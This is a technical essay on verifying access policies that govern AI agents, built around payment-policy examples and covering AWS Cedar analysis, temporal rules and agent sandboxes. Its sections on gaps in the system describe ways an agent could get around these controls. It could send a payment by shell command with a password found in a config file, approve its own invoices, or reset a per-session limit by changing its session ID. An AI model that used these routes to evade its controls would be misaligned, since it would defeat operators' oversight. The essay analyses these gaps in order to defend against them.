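Even a total conflict between rules can be deliberate. In an example from AWS's *policy integration* page, one rule lets an agent issue refunds below $500, and an "emergency shutdown" rule forbids all refunds. While the shutdown rule is in force, the refund rule has no effect, as intended.

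Most of these findings come without an example, because the defect is that no suitable request exists. Zhou and colleagues' checker can return a concrete request when a payment policy is too loose or too strict, but when a policy denies everything, it returns only a one-sentence explanation that no approved request remains possible.

### Plain-language authoring in AgentCore

AgentCore applies these checks to rules that a language model has drafted from plain English. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning identifies conditions that no request can satisfy, as well as policies that are "overly permissive" or "overly restrictive". The quoted terms could suggest that the checks compare the policy with what the administrator asked for.

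According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service offers its draft rules for review and deletes them after seven days. If the administrator's description contains several requirements, the service drafts a separate rule for each. The user receives the Cedar rule, the passage of the description it came from, and the analysis findings, according to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*.

AWS's *ListPolicyGenerationAssets*, a reference page for programmers, defines the possible findings. Four of them correspond to formulas for a single rule:

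| Finding | AWS's explanation | Formula that has no solution |
|---|---|---|
| `ALLOW_ALL` | allows all actions, a potential security risk | NOT P1 |
| `ALLOW_NONE` | allows no actions, unusable | P1 |
| `DENY_ALL` | denies all actions, may be too restrictive | NOT F1 |
| `DENY_NONE` | denies no actions, ineffective | F1 |

The other findings are `INVALID` for rules with validation errors, `NOT_TRANSLATABLE` for text that the service could not turn into a policy, and `VALID` for a policy that is "ready to use".

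None of these definitions refers to the administrator's description. The only finding about excess permission is `ALLOW_ALL`, so a policy counts as "overly permissive" only when a rule allows everything. AWS confirms this in its account of the design, which describes a rule that always allows a given action as "usually an indication of an overly permissive policy".

This measure catches only rules that allow everything. Suppose an administrator asks for refunds below $500 and the model writes 5,000. The rule still denies a refund of $6,000, so the analysis does not flag it. A rule that let anybody issue a refund of any amount except exactly one dollar would pass for the same reason. Similarly, the "overly restrictive" check catches only rules that deny everything. If the model wrote 50 instead of 500, the rule would deny most of the refunds the administrator wanted, but it would pass because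 it would still allow some.

The checks catch real mistakes, such as confusing "and" with "or". AWS reports that correcting the drafts this way significantly improves their accuracy, but gives no figures.

AWS runs the analysis again when a user saves a rule. By default, any finding blocks the rule, according to AWS's *CreatePolicy*. The alternative setting runs the analysis but accepts the rule regardless of the findings. No setting lets users accept one known finding, such as one caused by a deliberate shutdown rule, while still blocking on others. Users can also put a rule in log-only mode first, which records its effects without enforcing it.

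Another check runs when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway. It analyzes all the rules together for problems including conflicts and redundancy, and AWS reports that the operation fails if the check detects an error. In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule allows refunds below $100 for gold customers, while a forbid rule blocks refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule is sound alone, but together they allow no refunds because the forbid rule blocks every refund the permit rule allows.

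If payments were one of an agent's tools, policy B would pass at both stages. The rules would still have to be compared with the original text, which AWS asks users to do themselves. A second language model could help, but its judgement would not be a proof. The layout may make policy B's mistake harder to see. If the service split the finance department's sentence in two, the user might find "unless the request comes from the corporate network" beside a rule that permits payments by managers on the corporate network, and the two would seem to match. "Only during business hours" would be next to the other rule, which contains that condition.

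## Checks against a stated limit or an earlier policy

Policy B passes the generic checks because its fault appears only when it is compared with a written limit, such as "no payment outside business hours", or with the policy in force the day before. A solver uses the same kind of formula for both comparisons.

### Inclusion and equivalence

A policy P stays within another policy R if every request in P's permit set also belongs to R's. This relation is called inclusion, and the solver tests it with the formula already used to compare policies B and A:

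> P AND NOT R

Inclusion holds if this formula has no solution. If the reverse formula, R AND NOT P, has none either, the two policies are equivalent. The two answers together give four possible results, for which AWS uses these names in Cedar Analysis:

| P AND NOT R | R AND NOT P | P compared with R |
|---|---|---|
| no solution | no solution | equivalent |
| solution | no solution | more permissive |
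| no solution | solution | less permissive |
| solution | solution | incomparable |

Policy B is more permissive than policy A. If policy B had also omitted the rule for approved invoices, leaving only the network rule, it would be incomparable with policy A. It would allow midnight payments from the office, which policy A denies, but would not let a manager working from home pay an approved invoice at noon, which policy A allows.

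### Ceilings, floors and liveness

R can be a single limit written as a Cedar rule, even if no one would deploy it as a policy. Zhou and colleagues build their verification plans from such reference policies. Each check also has a domain D, which specifies the action and the kinds of principal and resource it covers. Without a domain, a business-hours limit would also stop auditors from viewing the audit log at night.

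| Check | What the policy must do | Formula | Passes if there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | allow nothing in D that R denies | P AND D AND NOT R | no solution |
| Floor | allow everything in D that R allows | R AND D AND NOT P | no solution |
| Liveness | allow at least one request in D that R allows | P AND R AND D | a solution |

A policy that denies everything stays below every ceiling, so liveness checks are needed to catch it. These checks are much weaker than floors, because a policy that let only one manager pay one invoice could pass them.

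The wording of a requirement determines which check it becomes. "Only during business hours" sets a necessary condition for access, so it becomes a ceiling. "Managers must be able to pay approved invoices" sets a sufficient condition, so it becomes a floor. A requirement that specifies exactly when access is allowed becomes both a ceiling and a floor.

For the payment policy, Zhou and colleagues use five checks, all with payment requests as their domain:

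| Check | Reference policy R | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Role and approval ceiling | manager AND (approved OR network) | passes |
| Business-hours ceiling | hours | **fails** |
| Off-network floor | manager AND hours AND approved AND NOT network | passes |
| On-network floor | manager AND hours AND network | passes |
| Liveness | manager AND hours AND (approved OR network) | passes |

For the business-hours ceiling, the solver receives B AND NOT hours. Policy B's first rule requires business hours, so it drops out, and the formula comes down to manager AND network AND NOT hours. Zhou and colleagues print a counterexample of this kind, which in shortened form looks like this:

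```
principal: Person::"P0"    { isFinanceManager: true }
action:    Action::"issuePayment"
resource:  Payment::"P0"   { invoice: Invoice::"I0" }
context:   { isBusinessHours: false, onCorporateNetwork: true }
```

The solver generated P0 and I0 as arbitrary names. The checker returns the request with a plain description of the failed check, so a person or language model revising the policy can identify which condition is missing.

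The floors guard against repairs that remove required access. Deleting the network rule would bring policy B below both ceilings, but managers could no longer pay unapproved invoices from the office during the day, so the policy would fail the on-network floor.

Bounds can also contradict each other. If the finance department added a floor that let managers pay urgent bills at night, no policy could satisfy both that floor and the business-hours ceiling. A solver can detect the conflict before anyone writes a policy by searching for a request that the floor says must be allowed and the ceiling excludes.

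### Comparison without a written limit

Many organisations have never written their limits down. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. The paper's tool, Margrave, compares the two versions of a policy and lists the requests whose outcome differs. This change-impact analysis needs no written limit because it uses the old version as the reference.

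The main example is a university's grading policy. Teaching assistants are supposed to assign and view internal grades, while faculty remain responsible for external grades. A careless edit gives the assistants the same rights as the faculty. Margrave lists eight newly allowed combinations, four of which involve external grades. An attentive administrator would see that adding teaching assistants should not have affected external grades. For the corrected edit, Margrave lists only combinations involving internal grades.

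A later edit lets family members of the faculty take courses and receive grades. Some of the changes Margrave lists involve people who are also faculty members, such as a professor married to another professor. Fisler and colleagues say only that such output would "hopefully" lead a maintainer to think of the married professors. Margrave cannot identify which changes are unwanted.

Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions about a request, leading to a decision. It merges the two diagrams into one whose endpoints pair the old decision with the new one, such as "deny before, permit now". Users can query the merged diagram, for example to confirm that an edit did not affect access to external grades. Merging two versions of the policy for a real conference-management program took two milliseconds. However, Margrave covers only part of the XACML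 language and leaves out complex conditions.

The same method would expose the flaw in policy B. Suppose the finance department's old policy let managers pay approved invoices in business hours, with no exception for the network. Adding the exception as in policy A allows one new case: an unapproved invoice, on the network, in business hours. Adding it as in policy B allows three new cases, two of them outside business hours. Someone who had asked for a looser approval rule would have reason to question the change in hours.

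AWS automates this comparison for its older policy language. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), a company can run the checks whenever a developer submits an edited policy. Deployment continues if the policy passes, and the developer has to review it if it fails. The check for new access corresponds to the formula NEW AND NOT OLD. AWS's reference page for this check, *CheckNoNewAccess*, points users to ready-made reference policies they can supply in place of the old version. The check then fails any policy that allows access the reference policy doesn't.

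AWS (2024) announced further checks for public access and for access to critical resources. For the public-access check, a customer names a type of resource, such as a storage bucket, and the check determines whether a policy would make a resource of that type public. AWS gives the example of a policy that accidentally makes a message queue public. AWS has already written the limit for this check, which is practical because few companies want their queues to be public.

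A check for new access is a poor way to evaluate deliberate changes. It would reject the network exceptions in both policy A and policy B, because both allow something new, but it would accept an edit that denied everything. The choice of reference also matters. If each version is checked only against the previous one, every extension a reviewer approves becomes part of the next baseline, which doesn't happen with a fixed reference policy.

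### Rewriting a policy without changing it

Equivalence is the right test when somebody reorganises a policy and wants its effect to stay the same. Language models often do this kind of work. On 18 August 2026, Google released a verifier for its policy language CEL, built on the solver Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) shows how an AI agent might rewrite a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

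```
original:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
rewritten: is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the rewritten rule allows port 443 whether or not `is_prod` is true. The verifier reports a violation, with port 443 and `is_prod` false as the counterexample. Once the agent puts parentheses around the two port conditions, the verifier proves that the rules are equivalent.

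The verifier can also check a limit on what a policy may allow, written as an assumption and an assertion. In Google's example, the assumption is that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy rejects it. The policy's first rule lets privileged programs into production without checking for approval or administrator status, so the verifier returns a request that fits the assumption but that the policy allows.

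When a possible violation depends on an application-supplied function that the verifier cannot interpret, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". Google guarantees that every violation the verifier reports is real. For nested data, such as lists within lists, the verifier searches only to a depth that the user can set, so a finding of no violations may depend on that setting.

Rewrites can also make a policy stricter. AWS describes a photo-sharing application with a single rule that lets users view and comment on their own photos and on anyone's non-private PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits it into a permit rule for owners, a permit rule for image files and a forbid rule for private files. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as less permissive, because the forbid rule also blocks owners from their own private photos. Replacing the forbid rule with a privacy condition on the second permit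 rule makes the new version equivalent to the original.

Equivalence preserves the old policy's mistakes along with everything else. Suppose policy B has been in force for a year, and a language model merges its two rules into one:

> manager AND (network OR (hours AND approved))

A solver would prove the merged rule equivalent to policy B, and a check for new access would also pass, but the rule would still allow the midnight payment. If the model corrected the fault by adding the business-hours condition to the exception, the equivalence check would fail, and the report would list the corrected policy as less permissive. A reviewer who expected the rewrite to leave permissions unchanged might then reject the correction.

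### Agents that ask for more access

Comparison is especially useful where permissions change often. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs AI agents in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA, each sandbox has a supervisor that enforces the policy outside the agent's workload. The supervisor checks outgoing requests and can allow reading while blocking writing through the same interface. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies formal methods to permission changes in long-running agents. One step is a containment query, another name for an inclusion check.

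Suppose an agent that can read a company's code repository proposes a wider policy for itself during a task. Checking the formula NEW AND NOT OLD shows whether the new policy would allow anything the old one doesn't, and might return an example, such as a request to write to the repository. A second check could compare the new policy with a ceiling to decide whether a person has to approve the change. If the ceiling includes writing to test branches but not to the main branch, the system could grant access to the test branches automatically and ask an engineer about access to the main branch.

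OpenShell's developers are moving its policies to Cedar. The reasons Raman (2026) gives in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* include "decidable policy comparison", Cedar's status as an open standard, and the prospect of temporal policies, which govern the order of events. Raman's November 2026 post lists the prover as still to come.

### Authors that nobody has to trust

A ceiling check uses only the policy, the schema and the ceiling. A policy that passes allows nothing above the ceiling, whether its author was a careful engineer or a language model following instructions that an attacker had planted in a document. A team can therefore accept policies from an author it doesn't trust, provided the author cannot alter the ceiling, the schema or the checker.

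Between the floor and the ceiling, however, the author chooses freely. Take the ceiling "no payment outside business hours" and the floor "managers can pay approved invoices during business hours". For a finance manager, the eight cases then divide as follows:

| Business hours | Invoice approved | Corporate network | Under these bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | must allow |
| yes | yes | no | must allow |
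| yes | no | yes | author chooses |
| yes | no | no | author chooses |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | must deny (four cases) |

Two free cases leave four possible policies, since each case can be allowed or denied. All four pass, but only policy A matches the finance department's rule. With the ceiling alone, the first four cases are all free, so 16 policies pass, including one that denies every payment.

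The real choice is much wider, because an author can use anything in the schema to divide these cases further. The ceiling also does not restrict who may pay. In Zhou and colleagues' scenario, each invoice records its creator, so a hostile author could add this rule to policy A:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  context.isBusinessHours
  && resource.invoice.creator == Person::"mallory"
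};
```

Any employee, including Mallory, could now pay Mallory's invoices during the day without approval. The policy still passes both bounds. The role and approval ceiling from the five-check plan would reject it and could return a payment by a clerk as a counterexample.

The five checks together leave no free cases. The two ceilings combine to manager AND hours AND (approved OR network), and the two floors cover exactly the same requests, so an author can choose only the policy's wording. Whoever wrote those bounds has, in effect, already written policy A. Systems such as AutoCedar, which produced the plans for Zhou and colleagues, also use a language model to write the bounds. Bounds save effort when they are simpler than the policy, and simple bounds leave the author more freedom.

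When an organisation adds a permit rule, it can check that rule against a ceiling without rechecking the rest of the policy. If each permit rule stays below the ceiling, so does any combination of them, and forbid rules can only reduce access further. This test is sometimes too strict. On its own, the network rule in the repaired policy B exceeds the business-hours ceiling, but the forbid rule keeps the whole policy below it. With a floor, the organisation has to check the whole policy after every change, because one new forbid rule can block requests that the floor protects.

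A company can also enforce a ceiling directly with a forbid rule, such as the business-hours rule, which Cutler and colleagues would call a guardrail. If an AI author can add rules but cannot delete that one, the engine will block payments outside business hours whatever the author adds, except where the forbid rule itself causes an error. Unlike the guardrail, the solver's check reveals the author's mistake before deployment. A company cannot enforce a floor in the same way if the author can write forbid rules, because these override any permit rule the company adds.

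### Counting what a policy allows

Policy B and a policy that lets every employee pay any invoice at midnight both fail a ceiling check. Counting the requests each policy allows can distinguish them. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, call this count a policy's permissiveness. To compare policies P and R, they count the requests that only P allows and the requests that only R allows. These counts are computed with a model-counting solver, which Eiers and colleagues had earlier used in Quacky, a tool for measuring permissiveness. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) places Quacky in a line of policy analysis that runs from Margrave through Zelkova to Cedar.

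Over the eight cases, policy A has a permissiveness of 3 and policy B has a permissiveness of 5. Policies with the same total can allow different payments. A policy that allowed only unapproved invoices off the network by day, and any invoice on the network by night, would also score 3 but would allow none of the payments that policy A allows.

Counts over real requests also depend heavily on how many values each field can take. Suppose an invoice's status can be any text of up to 20 lowercase letters. That gives N possible statuses, where N is about 2 × 10²⁸, and only one of them is "approved". For one manager and one payment, Policy A allows N + 1 combinations of hours, network and status, made up of every status on the network by day and one status off the network. Policy B allows 2N + 1, so its mistake almost doubles the count.

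Suppose a different mistake removes the permission to pay approved invoices from outside the network. Managers working from home could no longer pay any bills, but the count would fall only from N + 1 to N. An analyst could restrict the status to the few values the company uses, or give more weight to requests that are common in its logs. Either change would make the count better reflect what matters to the finance department, but somebody would have to choose the values or the weights.

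## What a proof about policy text leaves out of the running system

Policy A passes all five checks in its verification plan, but if the finance department adopts it, an employee working from home could still pay an invoice that nobody approved. This can happen even if the solver and the translation into formulas are both correct. The proof does not cover how the company fills in its requests, whether a payment reaches the policy engine, or what the payment program does after the engine returns "allow".

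### False data

The solver proved that policy A allows a payment from outside the corporate network only if the invoice's `status` is "approved". The proof doesn't cover how invoices get that status. If a clerk approves the wrong invoice, or a software fault marks a whole batch as approved, policy A allows the payments.

An AI agent can sometimes change the data that a policy's rules depend on. Suppose an agent has one tool for editing invoices and another for paying them, and a loosely written rule lets it edit any field. The agent can set an invoice's status to "approved" and then pay it. The payment stays below every ceiling in the verification plan, so no check of the payment rules will catch this. The company has to guard the status field as strictly as the payments.

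Correct data can also mean something different from what the rule's author assumed. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a bank whose customer-service agent may refund at most $2,500. The rule compares the refund tool's `amount` with 2500, and AWS notes that the document and the tool must use the same units. If the tool counts in cents, the real limit is $25. The opposite mistake, a limit written in cents for a tool that counts in dollars, would allow refunds of up to $250,000. Both rules are valid because the schema declares the amount only as a whole number.

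### Actions that bypass the engine

A policy engine controls only the actions that pass through it. In its product documentation, AWS guarantees the evaluation of every agent action that goes through the AgentCore gateway. Its feature announcement, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, claims more broadly that "every call passes through it".

The broader statement is true only if the agent has no other route. AWS notes in its introduction to Strands Box, a sandbox for agents, that agents also read files, run shell commands and execute generated code. An agent that finds the payment system's password in a configuration file could use a shell command to send a payment, and policy A would never be evaluated. To close such routes, a company needs other measures, such as a sandbox, network restrictions, and passwords that only the gateway holds.

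### Requests that misdescribe the action

The engine bases its decision on a description of an action, and that description may leave out what matters. Prempti is a policy layer for AI coding agents from the open-source security project Falco. According to CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026), it intercepts tool calls as the agent declares them. If an agent writes a malicious program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives the compile command and then `./main`, the command that starts the program, but no information about what the program does to the computer. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, recommends monitoring the operating system as well.

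Payments can have the same gap. Suppose the request to the engine identifies an approved invoice for 900, but the payment tool takes the amount from a separate field that the agent fills in. If the agent enters 9,000, the engine checks the invoice for 900 and the tool pays 9,000. The payment can also differ from what the engine checked if somebody changes the invoice between the check and the payment.

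### Rights that spread

A solver can prove that, for any staff list, policy A lets only finance managers make payments. The proof does not cover who might become a finance manager next month, because that depends on the rules for changing the staff list, which policy A does not contain.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this kind of change in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file, an account or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For an AI agent that can start helper agents, one command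 might be:

```
command delegate(agent, helper, account)
  if   pay in cell (agent, account)
  then create subject helper
       enter pay into cell (helper, account)
```

A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether the table is safe.

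The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the rights a subject has over itself record the square's symbol and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's state. Another right links each square to the next. Every instruction of the machine becomes a command, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. A particular right then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decides safety could therefore decide whether any Turing machine ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

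Safety becomes decidable under some restrictions:

- **One operation per command.** Commands test only for the presence of rights, so deleting a right never helps to cause a leak, and one new subject can stand in for all the others. That leaves a finite number of sequences to try. The `delegate` command breaks this restriction because it creates a helper and gives it a right in a single step.
- **No creation.** The table cannot grow, so it has only finitely many possible states. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, like the questions that Zelkova answers.
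- **No deletion, and one test per command.** Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that a ban on deleting and destroying is not enough by itself, but that safety is decidable if each command also tests for only one right.

Some systems are much easier to analyze. For the take-grant model, which has a small fixed set of rules for passing on rights, Lipton and Snyder (1977) found a method whose running time grows in proportion to the system's size.

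The undecidability result rules out a tool that answers correctly for every possible system, but exact answers may still be possible for a particular company, especially one with simple rules for appointing managers. "Leak" in this sense includes grants that everybody wants, such as a director appointing a new manager. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before testing for safety, so that only grants by others count.

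Cedar's analysis is decidable because it examines one decision at a time and leaves out how rights change. If an agent can start helpers, pass rights to them and edit the policy, verifying the system also requires analyzing those changes, which is harder.

### Order, totals and history

Because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, it cannot by itself enforce a $5,000 daily limit on an agent's transfers. If the agent makes three identical transfers of $2,000 in one day, only the first two should go through, but Cedar gives all three the same answer unless the application supplies a running total.

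AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses one tool to look up a customer, then invents a different account number and uses another tool to transfer money to it. Each call is acceptable on its own, and the mistake shows only when someone compares the two.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds such comparisons to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. A finance department could use Dogwood to require a recent approval for each payment:

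```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approveInvoice"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice: context.input.invoice,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule matches if, within the past hour, the approval tool returned "approved" for the same invoice. `input.invoice` is the invoice in the earlier event, and `context.input.invoice` is the one in the current request. Other operators count events, add up amounts, or test whether something has happened since an earlier event. This last test can limit each approval to one payment.

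InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood evaluates a temporal condition against the recorded events and passes the result to Cedar as an extra context field. But Cedar's automated analysis does not support temporal conditions, and AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

Mistakes in temporal rules are easy to make and can depend on a single word. Dogwood records a `request` event for a call and a `response` event once the call succeeds. Suppose the $5,000 limit applies to the total of `response` events, and the agent sends its three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. None has succeeded yet, so the total is still zero and all three go through. A limit on the total of `request` events would stop the third.

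A rule that enforces a waiting period between transfers should look for an earlier `response` event rather than a `request`. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a rule that forbids a transfer within one minute of the last completed one. If that rule used `request` instead, each new transfer would match its own event, and the rule would forbid every transfer. In Cedar, a generic check would detect a rule that denies everything.

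### How far the history reaches

According to AWS's product documentation, the history that temporal policies check covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID, so a caller who switches to a new ID starts again with an empty history. AWS's post on temporal policies claims that an agent cannot bypass them whatever it does, and calls the protection "tamper-proof", but AWS's authoring guide warns that a limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller".

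The stronger claim is reasonable if the agent has no control over the ID. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a signed token carries the ID between AgentCore's own components, and the agent's code cannot alter it. An application can also give each user one fixed ID, so that a limit covers all of that user's conversations. But if a gateway doesn't authenticate its callers, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history, and AWS calls temporal rules there "advisory only".

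AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further limits. No condition can look back more than 24 hours, which rules out a monthly budget. The rules do not control requests between a gateway and an agent's runtime if the two are in different AWS accounts or regions. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends all open sessions. An agent that had used up its daily allowance by noon could therefore start again from zero after an administrator edited an unrelated temporal rule.

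### AI-drafted Dogwood rules

AWS's AI authoring tool can also translate written rules into Dogwood. As with Cedar, it drafts a separate rule for each requirement and uses error messages to correct faulty drafts, but it first sets aside requirements that Dogwood cannot express. Dogwood's compiler checks that each rule is grammatical and that every name in it exists in the schema. These checks are weaker than the solver-based ones for Cedar rules. AWS states that validation does not confirm that a policy expresses what its author meant.

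One requirement in AWS's bank example blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. It leaves open whether failed attempts count. The tool's policy adds up `request` events, and AWS explains that this counts every attempt, including denied ones. The authoring guide, however, defines a `request` event as one recorded for each authorised request, and lists denied requests as errors. After a denied transfer of $60,000, the agent could not transfer even $10 for the next 12 hours if denied attempts count, but could do so at once if they don't.

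AWS's post on temporal policies shows how easily a rule can differ from its description. It presents seven controls for a private bank's trading agent, and at least three of the printed rules do something else:

| Requirement | What the printed rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A trade must use a portfolio returned by the client lookup | compares client profile IDs and ignores the portfolio ID | the agent can trade in another client's portfolio |
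| Trades in one session must not exceed $60,000 in total | adds up a cost field from price lookups | trades do not count towards the total |
| The agent loses trading access after 15 minutes without contact with an advisor | permits trades *unless* the advisor was in contact within 15 minutes | the rule permits trades only while the advisor is away |

If the schema declares the tools and fields that these rules mention, a check of grammar and names would accept all three.

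The way the rules combine is also a problem. Most of them are permit rules for the same trading action, so a trade has to match only one. The rule that requires approval for large trades permits any trade below $25,000. If a bank installed the rules together as printed, a small trade would need no client lookup, recent price or advisor. An agent could make any number of such trades, which the $60,000 limit was supposed to prevent.

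### Greenlight

AWS previewed Greenlight, a service for controlling AI agents, in December 2026. As Pogorelec reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before approving a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box.

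Greenlight mainly adds analysis of whole sequences of tool calls. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the industry analyst Frank Dickson describes a solver that searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. The rules can depend on earlier events in the task. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer files and send email could send a customer's file to a stranger.

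Dickson also summarises the assumptions in AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so the proof does not cover a faulty identity check that returns "verified". Greenlight has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies it, and a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. The access check applies to the runtime and gateway that the customer specifies, and does not rule out the agent reaching a different gateway. For some questions, the analysis gives no definite answer.

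AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made larger claims at the launch. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes him as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim about breaking rules is fair when the solver finds a proof and the assumptions hold, but misinterpretation is still possible because a language model turns the customer's documents into rules before any proof begins. Dickson similarly says that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct.

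Garman also argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. If errors are independent, the chance is 37%. Greenlight can block errors that break a rule, but the agent still has to find the right action afterwards. Refunding the wrong customer's order may break no rule if the amount is within the agent's limit.

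## Why no analysis of a policy alone can tell what its author meant

A better solver would not reveal whether a consistent policy is the one the company wanted, because the policy and its schema don't contain that information. The payment example is small enough to show this by counting.

### Counting the policies that pass

Suppose only finance managers can request payments. That leaves eight cases, one for each combination of business hours, approval and network. A policy can allow or deny each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible permit sets. Generic checks reject two of them, the one that allows everything and the one that allows nothing.

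An author can write any of the other 254 so that it passes every generic check. One way is to write a separate permit rule for each allowed case. The rule for paying an unapproved invoice from the office at midnight would be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when {
  !context.isBusinessHours
  && resource.invoice.status != "approved"
  && context.onCorporateNetwork
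};
```

Each rule matches its own case, so none is vacuous. No two rules match the same request, so none is shadowed. The policy has no forbid rules that could cancel a permit rule.

A clean report therefore barely narrows down which policy the company wants. For any single case, such as the midnight payment, 127 of the 254 permit sets allow it and the other 127 deny it. Larger schemas leave even more possibilities. If clerks can also send requests, there are 16 cases and 65,536 permit sets, of which 65,534 can pass. One of these lets managers pay any invoice at any hour, and it passes because it still denies clerks.

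In practice, some permit sets are much more plausible than others, and an analyser could take this into account. For example, it could flag that Policy B requires business hours in one rule but not in the other. That would be a useful hint, but it relies on an assumption about how people write policies. If the company wanted the exception to cover nights, the hint would be a false alarm.

### Swapping two roles

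Suppose the schema has another yes-or-no attribute, `isAuditor`, and someone replaces `isFinanceManager` with it in policy A. Auditors can now pay the invoices they are supposed to examine, and managers can no longer pay any.

Every generic check gives the same result for the new policy as for the original. The schema treats the two attributes alike, so if it allows a request, it also allows the request with the requester's values for those attributes swapped. The new policy decides the swapped request exactly as the original policy decides the unswapped one. Generic checks depend only on whether a certain kind of request exists, such as one that a rule matches, and if such a request exists for one policy, its swapped version exists for the other.

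The same argument applies to a reversed condition. If an author writes `!isBusinessHours` wherever the policy should have `isBusinessHours`, managers can pay only at night, and no generic result changes. The solver could detect the earlier mistaken forbid rule, which blocked payments during business hours, only because policy A's permit rule had the condition correct.

A role and approval ceiling would expose the swapped roles, but only if whoever wrote it named the right role. The solver could then return a payment by an auditor as a counterexample. A language model might also flag payments by auditors, based on what it has learned about companies. That would be a judgement about the world, and it might be wrong for a small charity where one person does both jobs.

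### Two readings of one sentence

Comparing the policy with the original English sentence can still leave the matter open. The sentence limits managers to business hours and to approved invoices, "unless the request comes from the corporate network". The exception can apply to one limit or to both:

> lifts approval only: manager AND hours AND (approved OR network)

> lifts both limits: manager AND ((hours AND approved) OR network)

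The first formula is policy A and the second is policy B. Zhou and colleagues intend the first, and the grammar supports it, because the exception comes directly after the approval requirement. But a company whose office network is behind a guarded door might well mean the second. Policy B would then be correct, and policy A would wrongly deny two of the eight cases. The business-hours ceiling would also be wrong, because it would reject policy B and return as the counterexample a payment the company wants to allow.

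Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related risk for the models they train. The same process defines both the training rewards and the test grades, so the models may partly learn the interpretations of ambiguous requirements built into that process. A model that always attached an exception to the nearest condition could do well on such a test and still write the wrong policy for this company.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

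Requirements engineering, the study of how to establish what a system should do, has a well-known account of what proof can contribute. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, summarises their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption describes the world as it is, whatever the system does. A specification describes behaviour that engineers can build directly into the machine. For the limit on hours, the three might be:

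- **Requirement (R):** No supplier receives money outside business hours.
- **Domain assumptions (K):** The application sets `isBusinessHours` correctly. It sends money at once, and only after the engine returns "allow".
- **Specification (S):** The engine allows a payment request only if `isBusinessHours` is true.

R follows from K and S together. The business-hours ceiling is S written as a formula, and a solver can prove that policy A meets it.

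According to Zave, this framework makes it possible to tell exactly when requirements work is complete. Jureta (2015) quotes the five conditions in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Two of them require proofs, one that K and S imply R and another that K and S are consistent. The consistency proof is necessary because a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent K and S would imply any R. Another condition limits S to matters that the machine shares with its surroundings and bars references to the future.

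The remaining two conditions are that K is true and that R expresses everything the customer wants from the project. Zave and Jackson ask that people check both informally. Both proofs can still succeed when K is false because an agent can bypass the policy engine, or when R is wrong because someone misread "unless".

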